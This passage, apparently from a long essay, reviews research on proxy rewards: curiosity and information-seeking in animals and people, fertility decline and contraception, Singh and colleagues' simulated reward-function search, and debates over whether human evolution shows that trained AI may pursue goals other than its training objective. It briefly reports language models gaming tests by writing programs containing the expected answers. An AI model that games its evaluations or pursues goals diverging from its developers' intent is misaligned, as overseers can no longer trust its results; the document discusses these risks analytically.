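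The rats' behaviour while they waited makes the result less decisive. Rats in the last group spent more time with their heads in the food tray during the silence that preceded food (an average of 1.8 seconds) than during the sound that meant no food (0.7 seconds). They had evidently learned that silence meant food, so the silence could have become rewarding just as a sound would. Ajuwon and colleagues conclude that an extended version of conditioned reinforcement, or both mechanisms together, could explain their results. Daddaoua, Lopes and Gottlieb (2016), in *Intrinsically motivated oculomotor exploration guided by uncertainty reduction and conditioned reinforcement*, found that monkeys also searched for cues about rewards both to reduce uncertainty and because positive cues attracted them.

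A third account is that animals enjoy looking forward to a reward, so the earlier they know it is coming, the longer they can savour it. *The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice* applies a model of this kind to monkeys choosing between targets that gave information always, half the time or never. The monkeys preferred targets that gave information more often. Like conditioned reinforcement, savouring explains the preference for information mainly by the effect of good news.

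### Differences between species

In the review by Ajuwon and colleagues, people, monkeys, mice, rats, pigeons and starlings all preferred advance information in at least some experiments, but goldfish did not, even though they had learned what the signals meant. The researchers who tested the goldfish took this as evidence that ordinary conditioning is not always enough to produce the preference, and that some species have a specialised mechanism for reducing uncertainty. This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from a single species of fish, and nobody has tested an invertebrate.

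The species also differ in how much food they will give up for information. Pigeons and starlings still choose the informative option when it gives 80 per cent less food. Rats have given up about 20 per cent, but often stop choosing information when they would lose more. People like to know outcomes early, but Anselme and Blaisdell write in *Differences in Paradoxical Choice Between Pigeons (Columba livia) and Rats (Rattus norvegicus)* that people have consistently failed to prefer an informative option with a smaller reward.

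Anselme and Blaisdell argue that the tests exaggerate the difference between pigeons and rats. They think both animals look for places where signals reliably predict outcomes, but the designs used with rats often make it harder to learn which option has those signals. The length of the wait also matters. Pigeons show the preference with waits of ten seconds, while several studies of rats needed at least 30 seconds to produce it, and in some of them even that was not enough. Until researchers test both species under conditions that motivate them equally, the difference in what they will give up is a poor measure of how curious each one is.

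### Abandoning a hopeless chase

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that the starlings' preference would make sense outside the laboratory. A predator that sees its prey escape can stop chasing and look for something else. In the experiment, a bird that learned no food was coming still had to wait out the ten seconds. Choosing the informative option lost the birds food because the experimenters had removed the main use of the information.

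Their model makes this precise. Suppose that a predator searches for a time s before each opportunity, chases for a time t, catches the prey with probability p, and spends a time h eating it. If it always chases to the end, its rate of success is

p / (s + t + ph).

If it learns at once whether the chase will succeed, and gives up whenever it won't, its rate is

p / (s + pt + ph).

Vasconcelos and colleagues assume that an animal ignores search time when it compares options. The second rate then becomes 1/(t + h), which does not depend on the probability of success because the animal spends time only on chases that succeed. Such an animal should prefer an informative option however rarely it yields food, and this is close to what the starlings did.

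However, search time matters for how much food the animal actually gets. Setting the two rates equal shows that the informative option yields more food only if

s < p₁t(1 − p₂) / (p₂ − p₁),

where p₁ is the chance of success with the informative option and p₂ the chance with the other. With chances of 20 and 50 per cent and a ten-second chase, s must be less than about 3.3 seconds. In the experiment, 25 seconds passed between trials. With gaps that long, even a starling that could abandon hopeless trials would get about half as much food from the informative option as from the other. The ability to give up therefore explains why information is valuable in the wild, but it does not make such an extreme preference profitable unless new opportunities come very quickly. The rest of the explanation has to be that starlings neglect search time, which may be harmless when the options differ less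 in how often they pay.

The model correctly predicts the effect of timing. When Vasconcelos and colleagues delayed the signal for one group of starlings until the end of the ten seconds, too late to save a predator any time, the birds almost never chose the informative option. A dislike of prolonged uncertainty would produce the same result, so the experiment supports the idea that early information matters but doesn't establish why. In its original form, the model also failed to explain why rats stop choosing information when they have to give up a lot for it.

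If the model is broadly right, the birds were drawn to a false reward of the same general kind as saccharin. Early information usually helps a forager, but the experimenters gave the birds the information without the benefit.

### Learning progress in people

News about the next meal or drink lasts only seconds, but much of human curiosity is about skills and subjects that take far longer to learn. A person with limited time has to avoid both what they already know and what they cannot learn. A reward for learning progress would steer them away from both, because neither allows further progress. *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people use such a reward.

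The researchers analysed the choices of 382 people playing an online game with four families of cartoon monsters. On each turn, a player picked a family, saw one of its members, guessed which of two foods it liked and found out whether the guess was right. In the easiest family, the monsters differed in one feature, which determined the food. In the next, they differed in two features but only one mattered, and in the third, the food depended on both features together. In the fourth, the answers were random, so there was nothing to learn. After 15 compulsory turns with each family, players could choose any family on each of another 250 turns. The researchers told about half of the players to learn as much as possible for a test at the end, and gave the others no goal.

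Ten and colleagues then modelled each person's choices by giving every family a utility,

U = w₁ × (recent success) + w₂ × (recent progress).

Recent success was the number of correct guesses in the last 15 turns with that family, and progress was the change in success from the earlier to the later part of those turns. The weights w₁ and w₂ could differ between players. For more than 70 per cent of players in each group, this model fitted better than models based on success alone, progress alone or random choice, even after a penalty for its extra complexity. Progress therefore helped to predict what players did, whether or not they were told to learn.

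The average weight on progress was only slightly above zero (0.08 in the group without a goal and 0.06 in the other, with standard deviations of about 0.64), so most people did not necessarily seek progress. Many players probably had negative weights, and so tended to leave a family on which they were improving. Among players whose choices depended mainly on progress, 64 per cent mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35 per cent of those who mainly chose families on which they were doing badly. Since the researchers formed these groups from the players' own choices, the difference might partly reflect ability.

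The players with a test to prepare for spent 36.9 per cent of their turns on the random family, compared with 23.4 per cent for players without a goal and the 25 per cent expected by chance. The instructions slightly improved average performance at the end, but they also led some people to keep working on a task where there was nothing to learn. This could seem reasonable to the players, because someone who wants to master all four families appears to have the most left to learn about the one with the worst results, and can't be sure that its answers are random.

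Learning progress is also hard to measure. If someone guesses at random, their success rate will typically change by about 26 percentage points between seven guesses and the next eight through luck alone. With so few guesses, a lucky run can look like learning. The brain's estimate of progress is therefore itself a proxy, and it may be least reliable at the start of a new activity, when the learner has few results to go on.

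Other experiments also find that people seek both learning progress and novelty. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues found that adults stayed longer with sequences of events when they were learning faster, and that both expected progress and novelty influenced what they chose to explore next. In *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (2024), the same group reported similar choices in 102 four-year-olds playing a touchscreen game. Children who were more interested in making progress also learned better.

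### Novelty, effort and unwelcome answers

Novelty can attract people even when they have little to gain from it. *Recurrent Neural Network Exploration Strategies During Reinforcement Learning Depend on Network Capacity* describes an experiment by Gershman and Niv with the same odds as the pigeon experiments. People could choose a familiar option that paid 50 per cent of the time or a new one that, judging by their earlier experience, would pay only 20 per cent of the time. They chose the new one on more than 40 per cent of trials. Choosing it exactly 40 per cent of the time would earn them, on average, 38 rewards per 100 choices, compared with 50 if they always chose the familiar option. This loss is much smaller than the pigeons', and trying the new option could at least reveal that it was better than expected.

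Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, studied longer searches, in which people made a series of decisions to find money. The participants explored too much and kept going to new parts of the environment when this didn't help. In the model that best described their behaviour, how strongly novelty attracted them depended on how optimistic they were about finding a larger reward. If this model is right, some apparent curiosity in adults is partly hope for more money, and falls between an intrinsic and an extrinsic drive.

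Young children may explore new things simply because those things catch their attention. This is hard to test because children usually also know little about new things, so they could be exploring to learn. A 2025 experiment, *Perceptual Novelty Drives Early Exploration in a Bottom‐Up Manner*, separated the two explanations and found that a new appearance was enough to increase exploration. The researchers suggest that an immature attention system is responsible. Children who explore for this reason may still learn a great deal, but the learning would be a by-product of being easily distracted.

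According to a 2026 study, *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity*, the effort people expected to make to get an answer did not affect how curious they were. Similarly, hunger doesn't fade because food is far away. In both cases, the effort has to be weighed later, when the person decides whether to act.

People also seek answers that are likely to upset them. In *Role of the striatum in counterfactual information seeking*, Lau, Sakaki and colleagues (2026) used brain scans to study people's urge to find out what would have happened if they had chosen differently, even though the answer can bring regret. In an earlier scanning study, *Choosing to view morbid information involves reward circuitry*, people chose whether to see images of death, violence or harm. Choosing to see them was associated with activity in the striatum, including the nucleus accumbens, as ordinary curiosity is. This activity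 was linked to making the choice, not to seeing the images. The researchers warn against concluding that such images are rewarding, because these brain regions are involved in many other processes.

Some people will even accept pain. In *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure* (2022), participants were left alone to think, with a device that could give them electric shocks. Most of those who used it tried all four types of shock, and many said afterwards that they had been curious. But they did not particularly favour the shock of unpredictable strength, which we might expect a curious person to choose. A few gave themselves hundreds of shocks, which curiosity about how a shock feels can hardly explain.

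### What ends curiosity

Unlike thirst, curiosity doesn't depend on a bodily quantity that can reach a sufficient level, so it has to end in other ways, the simplest of which is getting an answer. In the shock experiments, fewer people shocked themselves in the study that let them try each strength beforehand, as one would expect if trying them had already satisfied some of their curiosity.

However, each answer settles only one question. A starling that sees the colour for food has nothing more to find out about that trial, but the colour doesn't help it predict the next one. Its preference for information can therefore continue for as long as the experimenter keeps offering it, because the bird never learns enough about its chances of a meal. Modirshanechi and colleagues suggest that their findings may help explain the overuse of social media, which also offers an endless supply of new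 things. Nothing comparable to a full stomach marks the point at which such use becomes excessive.

Learning can also increase curiosity. The economist George Loewenstein proposed that people become curious when they notice a gap between what they know and what they want to know. Someone who knows nothing about a subject may have no gap to notice. As *Curiosity-Driven Exploration with Information Bottleneck Representations and Matrix-Based Mutual Information* (2026) summarises his theory, partial knowledge can raise new questions and make people more curious, until they learn enough to satisfy their curiosity.

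When an activity takes many attempts to learn, a fall in progress seems to be the signal to stop. *Autistic traits foster effective curiosity-driven exploration* (2024) cites evidence that people playing a learning game were more likely to leave an environment when they were learning little from it. But progress falls to zero when someone has mastered a task, when the task is impossible, and when a learner is stuck just before a breakthrough, so a learner who relies on this signal alone will sometimes give up too soon. The players who kept returning to the random monsters made the opposite mistake, and their own lack of improvement was the only thing in the game that could have corrected it.

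According to the review by Ajuwon and colleagues, animals' first reactions to a new object, such as changes in breathing and pupil size, fade quickly with repetition. They fade whether or not the animal has learned anything useful about the object.

### A slow and uncertain benefit

Drinking changes a mouse's blood within about ten minutes, soon enough for the mouse to learn from the effect. The benefit of exploring may come weeks later, in a situation the animal couldn't have foreseen, or may never come. An animal can therefore hardly learn which explorations were worthwhile, but selection can still favour a general tendency to explore. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, a 2025 review, suggests that animals find novelty rewarding because it leads them into new parts of their environment, where their genes might do better than those of their competitors.

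This is plausible, but there is little evidence for the later benefit. The review by Ajuwon and colleagues describes several findings that fit. Rats learn the layout of a maze they explore without reward, and people remember answers better when they were curious about the question. Eurasian jays can recall details of their surroundings that they picked up incidentally more than 24 hours earlier. However, the jays had not sought those details, and in the choice experiments the information is worthless once the outcome arrives. Researchers still need to show that an animal will seek out information it has no use for and then use it much later, without prompting. None of this work measures effects on survival or offspring.

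However, experimenters can trigger the drive directly. The same review describes an experiment by Ahmadlou and colleagues in which stimulating a brain circuit with light made animals prefer investigating new objects to eating. As with Olds's electrodes, the stimulation produced the motivation whether or not there was anything worth finding out.

If curiosity benefits animals mainly because they later use what they learn, it should be strongest in young animals, which know least and have the most time to benefit. Almost no one has studied how the preference for advance information changes with age. Ajuwon and colleagues propose studying this in the common cuttlefish, which lives for only about two years, so researchers could test the same animals from youth to old age.

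## Contraception and the argument from human evolution

Sex leads to offspring much more directly than drinking water or satisfying curiosity does, but it is still a proxy for fitness. Selection gave people sexual desire and a readiness to love and look after children. For most of human history, couples who acted on the desire usually had children eventually, whether or not they planned to. Contraception lets people satisfy the desire without conceiving. Sexual pleasure is then a false reward with respect to reproduction, though sex may still serve fitness in other ways, such as keeping parents together.

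A starling that gives up food for a signal presumably has no idea why the signal attracts it. People who use contraception, by contrast, know the biological function of sex and use that knowledge to get the reward without the offspring. Some AI researchers think contraception shows what could go wrong when developers train an intelligent machine.

### How much contraception explains

In *World Population Prospects 2024*, the United Nations put the world's fertility rate at 2.25 births per woman, down from 3.31 in 1990. The fertility rate is the number of children a woman would have if current birth rates applied throughout her childbearing years. Where few children die, a population needs a rate of about 2.1 to replace itself. IISD's *Global population to peak this century* reports that more than half of all countries and areas are below that level, and the world as a whole may be too. Aris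 (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, describes a new paper by the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, who expect the world's population to peak in 2056, three decades earlier than the United Nations does.

Contraception explains how people can have few children without giving up sex, but not why they want few. *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely* (Collins and Page, 2018) cites a study of Danish twins that included women born between 1870 and 1910, who lived through the country's main fertility decline. Even the youngest of these women were about 50 when the contraceptive pill went on sale in 1960.

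*Cultural change beyond adoption dynamics* sets out one evolutionary explanation, which starts from child survival. When fewer children die young, parents' investment in each child makes more difference to how that child fares, so parents may have fewer children and spend more on each one's health and schooling. They also have to choose between raising children and investing in their own education and skills. Economists add that time with children costs more when parents could earn more by working. Collins and Page list income, women's employment, child survival and contraception among the possible causes, and note that researchers still disagree about their effects. The Institute for Family Studies' *Cohort changes in fertility patterns and the role of shifting priorities* (2026) argues that the usual economic explanations do not account for low fertility in six rich countries, and that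 norms about work, parenting and leisure also matter.

Because more children now survive, the decline in births has not clearly reduced the average number of children per woman who live to have children of their own. That average must have been only about two for most of human history, however many children women bore, because the population grew very slowly. Unlike in the past, many people could now raise far more children than they do.

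Having fewer children might still increase long-term fitness if it made later descendants richer and more successful. In *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012) tested this in a modern post-industrial society and found that small families improved descendants' social position but reduced their number in the long run. At least in that population, people with small families gave up fitness for something else.

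### Is selection raising fertility again?

When people can choose how many children to have, inherited differences in how much they want children can affect family size more. In the Danish twin study, genes explained almost none of the variation in women's fertility before the decline, but as much as 40 to 50 per cent during it. Most estimates for modern populations are between 20 and 40 per cent. Collins and Page also cite a Danish group born in 1968 and 1969, in which the 8.8 per cent who had at least four siblings had 15.1 per cent of the group's children by the end of 1994. But the group's members were only about 26 by then, so some of that difference may reflect having children earlier rather than having more.

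Collins and Page replaced one part of the United Nations' forecasting model with a standard equation for selection on an inherited trait. Leaving out random variation, fertility in a country that has completed its decline changes every five years by

Δf = (h²/g)(θ − f),

where f is the average number of children per woman, h² is the share of variation due to genes, g is the number of five-year periods in a generation, and θ is the average size of the families that children come from. θ is larger than f because large families contribute more children. If one woman has one child and another has three, the average is two children per woman, but the four children come from families with an average size of 2.5.

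They assumed that family sizes vary as independent chance events do, in which case θ is always f + 1. With their values of h² = 0.3 and g = 6, fertility rises by 0.05 children every five years, or 0.3 per generation. They project world fertility of 2.21 at the end of the century, compared with 1.82 in the original model, and a population of 12.4 billion in 2100, compared with 11.3 billion.

This rise is the same however low fertility has already fallen, so nothing in the equation can keep fertility down. Collins and Page acknowledge their assumption that no new social or environmental change will reduce it. But the United Nations (2024) expected about 10.2 billion people in 2100, 6 per cent fewer than it had forecast a decade earlier, and said that birth rates in some countries were even lower than anticipated. Selection could still be slowly raising fertility while faster cultural changes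 lower it.

Kolk, Cownden and Enquist (2014), in *Correlations in fertility across generations*, modelled both forces. People in their model inherit a preference for a small or large family, but can also copy other people's way of life. Colleran (2016), in *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, explains that 80 per cent of the simulated population starts with a latent preference for low fertility. Once a way of life with few children appears, it spreads quickly among this group. But people who still prefer large families have more children, and if those children reliably inherit the preference, high fertility eventually takes over. Low fertility lasts only if new ways of life that favour small families keep appearing quickly.

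Even without such novelties, a recovery requires children to resemble their parents closely enough in family size. If women in a high-fertility group have 1.25 daughters each, but only three-quarters of those daughters go on to have large families, each generation of the group is only 94 per cent as large as the one before, unless outsiders join. *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* found that the link between generations has weakened in France. After allowing for social and economic differences, it was only half as strong among women born in the 1960s as among those born in the late 1920s. Most earlier studies of rich countries had found it stable or growing.

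Even if selection raises fertility, it won't necessarily make people want to spread their genes. Collins and Page take no position on which inherited traits matter, but mention the desire for children, conscientiousness, success in attracting a partner and physical fertility as possibilities. Selection could favour people who love children more or who are careless with contraception, and in either case it would be adjusting the proxies again.

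### The argument about AI

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses human evolution to explain a possible problem in machine learning. Developers train a neural network by adjusting it to score well on an objective. The trained network might itself search for ways to achieve a goal, and that goal might differ from the objective. The paper compares training to natural selection and the trained network to a human brain. Selection favoured genetic fitness, but people pursue goals of their own, and some decide not to have children.

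They give a simple non-biological example. Developers train an agent to reach the door in a series of mazes, and every door happens to be red. An agent whose goal is to reach doors and an agent whose goal is to reach red things score equally well. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects, only the first still does what the developers wanted.

Hubinger and colleagues also explain why training might favour a proxy over the real objective. Finding out at every step what serves a distant goal takes a lot of computation. If children cared only about reproducing, they would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly reduces their chance of having offspring twenty years later, whereas pain teaches them at once. A proxy saves the learner this work. (In simulations, too, agents rewarded only for fitness do badly.)

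Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares gave the comparison a central place in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that our ancestors' taste for sweet and fatty food led them to eat healthily, but that a small difference between what people pursued and what was good for them became a large one when technology made Oreos possible. Sucralose and contraception are other examples. The argument runs roughly as follows:

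1. Natural selection favoured human ancestors according to how many descendants they left.
2. The people it produced mostly want other things, such as sex, children, tasty food and status, which used to go together with leaving descendants.
3. New technology lets people get these things while leaving fewer descendants than they could, and they often use it that way.
4. Developers likewise select AI systems by their results in training, and cannot directly choose what a system will want.
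5. A powerful AI will have options that it never had in training.

The conclusion is that such an AI is likely to want something other than what its developers trained it for, and that the difference will grow as it gains more options.

Hubinger and colleagues make a much weaker claim than this. They offer evolution as an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, as proof that such a mismatch can happen. One case is enough to show that a mismatch is possible. To show that it is likely in AI, Yudkowsky and Soares need to show that training resembles evolution in the ways that caused the mismatch, and most of the objections concern this resemblance.

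### Does training resemble evolution?

Quintin Pope's *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* argues against a related prediction, that AI abilities will suddenly leap ahead as human abilities did. His reasoning also applies to motives. Animals learn a great deal during their lives, but most of it is lost when they die. Selection then changes the mix of inherited traits very slightly. It can therefore shape the learning process and its rewards, but it cannot correct what an adult has learned to want. AI developers, by contrast, repeatedly adjust the network itself according to how it behaves. If selection could have adjusted people's brains this way whenever they preferred sex without children, they might have turned out differently.

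Hubinger and colleagues had already noticed part of this difference. Selection has to specify a brain through DNA, while training sets each of a network's parameters directly. Early humans also could not discover that genes existed, so selection could have made them want to spread their genes only by building in a model of what genes are. A language model, in contrast, is trained on many descriptions of what people want from it.

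Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that knowing the mechanism behind a historical case doesn't make the case irrelevant. If a difference in mechanism were enough to rule out a comparison, we could hardly ever compare anything with the past. He adds that fitness has always limited human culture, and did so more effectively when culture changed slowly. This shows that evolution may still be evidence, but not how strong that evidence is. The example of the red doors is a better reply to Pope, because the developers in it adjust the agent's behaviour directly and still cannot tell from its scores what goal it is pursuing.

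Kaj Sotala objects in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait, and was never a fixed target for training humans, because the favoured traits change with the environment. Developers who train a network to classify pictures reward the same thing every time, so the network should be much more likely to do what they selected it for. This is a good reason to expect better results within the range of situations used in training, but it is less reassuring about new situations, because the reward for reaching a door was also constant.

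A critic of the 2025 book proposes in *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy* that training is more like selective breeding than natural selection, because breeders have a purpose and can keep choosing the animals that best fit it. Dogs are friendlier to people than wolves are. But breeders judge an animal by what it does in the situations they observe, much as developers judge a model. Dogs also never gain new options comparable to those that technology gave humans.

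In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Steven Byrnes distinguishes natural selection from the brain it produced, which is itself a learning system. He compares AI training to one person's learning over a lifetime, and the genome roughly to the code that programmers write, including the rewards. The question is then how a brain with certain inborn rewards comes to want particular things. This makes the outlook somewhat better, because inborn rewards can work well, as they did for the salt-deficient rats. Programmers, unlike natural selection, can also think ahead about which rewards to write.

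But people learn under inborn rewards and still end up using contraception and drinking diet soda. Byrnes's comparison therefore leaves two places where a mismatch could arise. The programmers may write a reward that does not match what they want, or the system may learn to pursue something other than the reward. Every section so far has given examples of the first from human biology. Alex Turner's objection concerns the second.

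### Does a trained agent want its reward?

Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. For instance, a reward optimizer rewarded for eating pizza would choose the reward over the pizza if it could have only one. Turner argues that common training methods will not generally produce such agents. Reward makes the behaviour that led to it more likely, but the agent need not think or care about the reward.

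This separates what an agent wants from what its training reinforced, which seems at first to support Yudkowsky and Soares, but it also reveals a weakness in their comparison. People who don't care about fitness count as a failure only if a designer would have wanted them to care about it. Developers use the training reward as a proxy for what they want. They would much rather have a system that cares about its users than one that cares about its reward, so an AI that failed to want its reward might be a success.

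An AI might also want something its developers never considered, and Turner's argument doesn't rule that out. The argument is also narrower than its title suggests. Turner later limited it to methods that adjust an agent's behaviour without having it learn a model of its environment. People sometimes plan by predicting how rewarding an outcome will be, and an AI that planned this way could come to seek reward for its own sake.

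Language models sometimes get high scores by cheating, for example by writing a program that contains the expected answers to its tests. Turner replies on his website, TurnTrout, that such a model has usually found an unintended solution to the task, which is different from pursuing reward itself. If he is right, cheating does not refute his essay, but it does show that training can reinforce something the developers did not want. Researchers have begun to measure separately how strongly language models seek high grades.

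### Eight billion people

Another objection is that humans have done extremely well by evolution's measure. There were about 8.2 billion people in 2024, far more than there have ever been of any large wild animal. A comment on the online essay *The Evolution Argument Sucks* suggests that a stronger urge to reproduce would have left fewer people alive in 2026, because it might have crowded out the other abilities that made human numbers grow. On this view, our weak interest in fitness itself was not a mistake.

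Many people also want children for their own sake, and contraception has not removed that desire. If an AI's concern for people lasted as its power grew, just as parental love has lasted since contraception became available, the outcome might not be so bad.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply to this in *A lot of people want kids*, a page on their book's website. They point out that people compete much more for promotions and places at elite universities than for chances to donate to sperm and egg banks, although the banks pay, and that most tyrants did not use their power to have thousands of children. They also imagine a treatment that prevents disease by replacing all the DNA in a child's cells with something else, without changing the child's personality. They expect that most parents would eventually accept it, which would show that parents care about their children and not about their genes.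 They argue that an AI's idea of friendliness could end up as far from ours as such children are from genetic fitness.

The thought experiment makes it plausible that people do not value genes as such, but it can't show how often minds will come to value something other than what they were selected for. The number of people alive doesn't settle that either, because selection favours some inherited variants over others and has no target population size. The large population does show that proxies can serve fitness very well for a long time, even through great changes such as farming, before they diverge from it.

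### What biology can decide

The evidence strongly supports the claim that selection for leaving descendants can produce minds that mostly want other things. It also supports the claim that new options, such as contraception, can widen the gap between satisfying those wants and leaving descendants. However, contraception is only one cause of small families, and the long-term effect depends on whether inherited differences eventually raise fertility again. Both claims can be true even if people still reproduce.

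Facts about biology can't settle whether training an AI is similar enough to human evolution to produce the same result. Our ancestors evolved without modern contraception, so selection could not act on how their desires would lead them to use it, whereas developers can put blue doors in the maze, see which way the agent goes and train it again. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that direct evidence about AI systems, even poor evidence, is much better than an analogy with evolution. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that developers cannot safely give an AI in training all the options it would have if it were more powerful than its developers. We can't learn from human evolution how an AI would use those options, because selection involved no attempt to correct mistakes in advance.

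## Reward functions evolved in simulation

Programmers can use simulations to do something like rerunning human evolution with different desires, on a small scale. They give simulated agents different reward functions, let each agent learn for a lifetime, and see which functions lead to the highest fitness. The programmers define fitness as a score, such as the amount of food an agent eats, so they can compare agents rewarded only for fitness with agents also rewarded for other things.

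### A search for the best reward

Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, describe two searches, one inside the other. The inner search is the agent's own learning, in which it uses rewards to find good behaviour in the environment where it lives. The outer search plays the part of natural selection, and looks for the reward function that makes such an agent fittest on average:

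r* = arg max 𝔼[F(h)] over all r in R, with E ∼ P and h ∼ ⟨A(r), E⟩.

Here A is the agent, including its learning method and all its settings. R is the set of reward functions it could have, and r is one of them. P is a probability distribution over environments, and E is an environment drawn from it. The history h is everything the agent observes and does during a life in E with reward function r. F gives each history a fitness score, and 𝔼 is the average over environments and over chance events within each life. "Arg max" picks the r with the highest average fitness score, the optimal reward function r*.

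R includes a function that rewards the agent only for fitness, so by definition r* cannot do worse than that function. Only experiments can show whether r* does better, and what it rewards.

Singh and colleagues expected the search for a reward function to pick up regularities common to all the environments, such as the fact that food comes in boxes, while learning would pick up what is particular to one environment, such as where the boxes are.

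### Opening boxes before there is food

In the first experiment, an agent lived on a grid of 36 squares, divided by walls into four rooms. Two of the corners each held a box. A closed box contained food, but the food escaped one step after the agent opened the box, so the agent had to eat at once. An open box had a 10 per cent chance of closing at each step, which also refilled it. Fitness was the number of times the agent ate.

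The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions, which could depend on whether the agent was hungry and whether each box was open, half-open or closed, but not on the agent's location. In one version of the experiment, the agent lived for 10,000 steps with food available throughout. In another, it lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes stayed empty for the first half.

In both versions, agents with the best reward function ate more than agents with the best function based on fitness alone. In the version with a foodless first half, the best function gave 0.3 or 0.5 for having just eaten, −0.01 for being hungry beside a box that had just opened, and −0.05 for being hungry at any other time. Opening a box therefore earned no positive reward, but it briefly reduced the penalty for being hungry. This led the agent to practise finding and opening boxes during the first half of its life, so it was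 ready when the food appeared. An agent with the fitness-based function had no reason to prefer opening boxes to anything else until then. In the version with food throughout, the best function gave a positive reward for opening boxes.

Even the best fitness-based reward function indirectly encouraged exploration. It gave a small negative reward for every step the agent spent hungry. Because the agent's initial estimates were close to zero for all actions, the actions it tried soon looked worse than the ones it hadn't, so it tried them all. Agents that received exactly zero reward when hungry lacked this incentive and ate much less.

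The best function also gave more reward for eating when both boxes were open. Agents with this function ran back and forth between the boxes, while agents with the fitness-based function mostly waited beside one box for it to close. Running was better because the trip took fewer than ten steps on average, and an open box took about ten to close. But some other reward functions led to a kind of excess, comparable to overeating, in which agents kept both boxes open even more often but ate less because they didn't stop for the food.

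### The hidden worm

The second experiment used a grid of nine squares, arranged as three dead-end corridors. A worm sat at the end of one corridor, and the agent could detect it only from the same square. When the agent ate the worm, another appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. Fitness was the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps.

The reward had two parts:

r = β₁ × (1 if the agent has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (1 − 1/c),

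where c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same situation. The second part is zero for an action the agent has only just taken and reaches 0.9 after ten steps. Singh and colleagues searched for the best weights, β₁ and β₂, and averaged the results over 200 environments.

| Reward | β₁ (eating) | β₂ (actions not tried recently) | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
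| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None (random movement) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best combination | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The agent rewarded only for eating did far worse than one that moved at random because of how it planned. It built a model of its world by counting how often each action had led to each result, and at every step it followed the best plan according to that model. But the model treated the agent's current observations as a complete description of the world and kept no record of which corridors the agent had just checked or where it had last eaten.

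At first such an agent wanders at random, because no action has yet led to food and all look equally good. When it finds a worm, its model learns one route to food. The next worm appears in a different corridor, but the model still assigns some chance of food to the old one. Each failed visit lowers that estimate but never to zero, because the one success stays in the count. The estimate for every other corridor is zero, so the agent keeps returning to the old corridor, where the worm cannot be, and the worm stays in the new one because nothing eats it.

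The agent with the best reward function had the same faulty model, which Singh and colleagues said would "hallucinate" food. The bonus for neglected actions outweighed the model's errors and led the agent to visit all the corridors. Over a lifetime, eating earned this agent only about 60 units of reward, whereas the bonus, which did not count towards its fitness, would have earned it thousands.

### What the extra reward makes up for

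These results agree with Samuelson and Swinkels's argument, which Singh and colleagues cite, that rewarding intermediate acts helps only when an agent understands its world imperfectly. The agent was limited by its model in the worm experiment and by its short life in the box experiment. With enough time in an unchanging environment, the agent in the box experiment would have learned the best behaviour from a simple reward for fitness.

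An extra reward only partly compensates for a bad model. The layout of the corridors implies that an agent that remembered where it had already looked would need fewer than nine steps per worm on average and would eat about 1,150 worms in a lifetime. The agent with the best reward function ate roughly a third as many, so a programmer who wanted it to eat more would do better to give it a memory.

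Programmers already had another kind of extra reward, the shaping reward, which speeds up learning without changing which behaviour is best. Its influence fades as the agent learns. Singh and colleagues point out that a shaping reward wouldn't have been enough here. One for opening boxes might have faded before the food arrived, and the worm-hunter needed encouragement to explore for its whole life because its model never became adequate.

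The experiments were also limited by their design. The worlds were tiny and, more importantly, the researchers chose what the reward functions could respond to. They included the bonus for neglected actions because they expected it to help, so the search could find a good weight for the bonus but could not have produced the bonus itself. They also tested the reward functions in the same kinds of environment used to select them. The results therefore don't show how a well-chosen proxy performs when conditions change, which is why proxies fail in the cases of contraception and hyperventilation.

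*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) reviews studies that learn reward functions by gradual adjustment instead of trying thousands of them. In one study, rewards learned over many lifetimes also helped other kinds of agent and still worked after the rules of the environment changed. So a learned reward can be useful to agents other than the one whose weaknesses shaped it.

A standard textbook advises programmers to use rewards to specify what an agent should achieve, not how. Singh and colleagues still consider this good advice for anyone writing a reward by hand, because agents often learn to reach rewarded subgoals without reaching the final goal. Their own best reward functions don't follow this advice, but those functions came from an extensive search in which every candidate was evaluated by the final goal.

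### Is there a line between extrinsic and intrinsic rewards?

In both experiments, a single search produced a reward for eating and a reward for something like play or exploration. Singh and colleagues conclude that extrinsic and intrinsic rewards differ only in degree. Eating is directly related to fitness, while exploring is related to it through a longer chain of events, and many rewards lie in between.

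Baldassarre distinguishes more sharply between signals that arise from regulating the body and signals that arise from events in the brain. In *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, Barto, Singh and Lewis argue against a similar distinction between rewards from outside the agent and rewards from inside it. They point out that all reward signals come from inside the agent, and that most depend on both internal and external conditions. The reward from food depends on how full the animal is, and a reward for curiosity depends on outside events as well as on the animal's ability to predict them. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, also says that the reward signal comes from the animal's nervous system. But this doesn't refute Baldassarre, because the body's regulation and the brain's predictions are both inside the animal.

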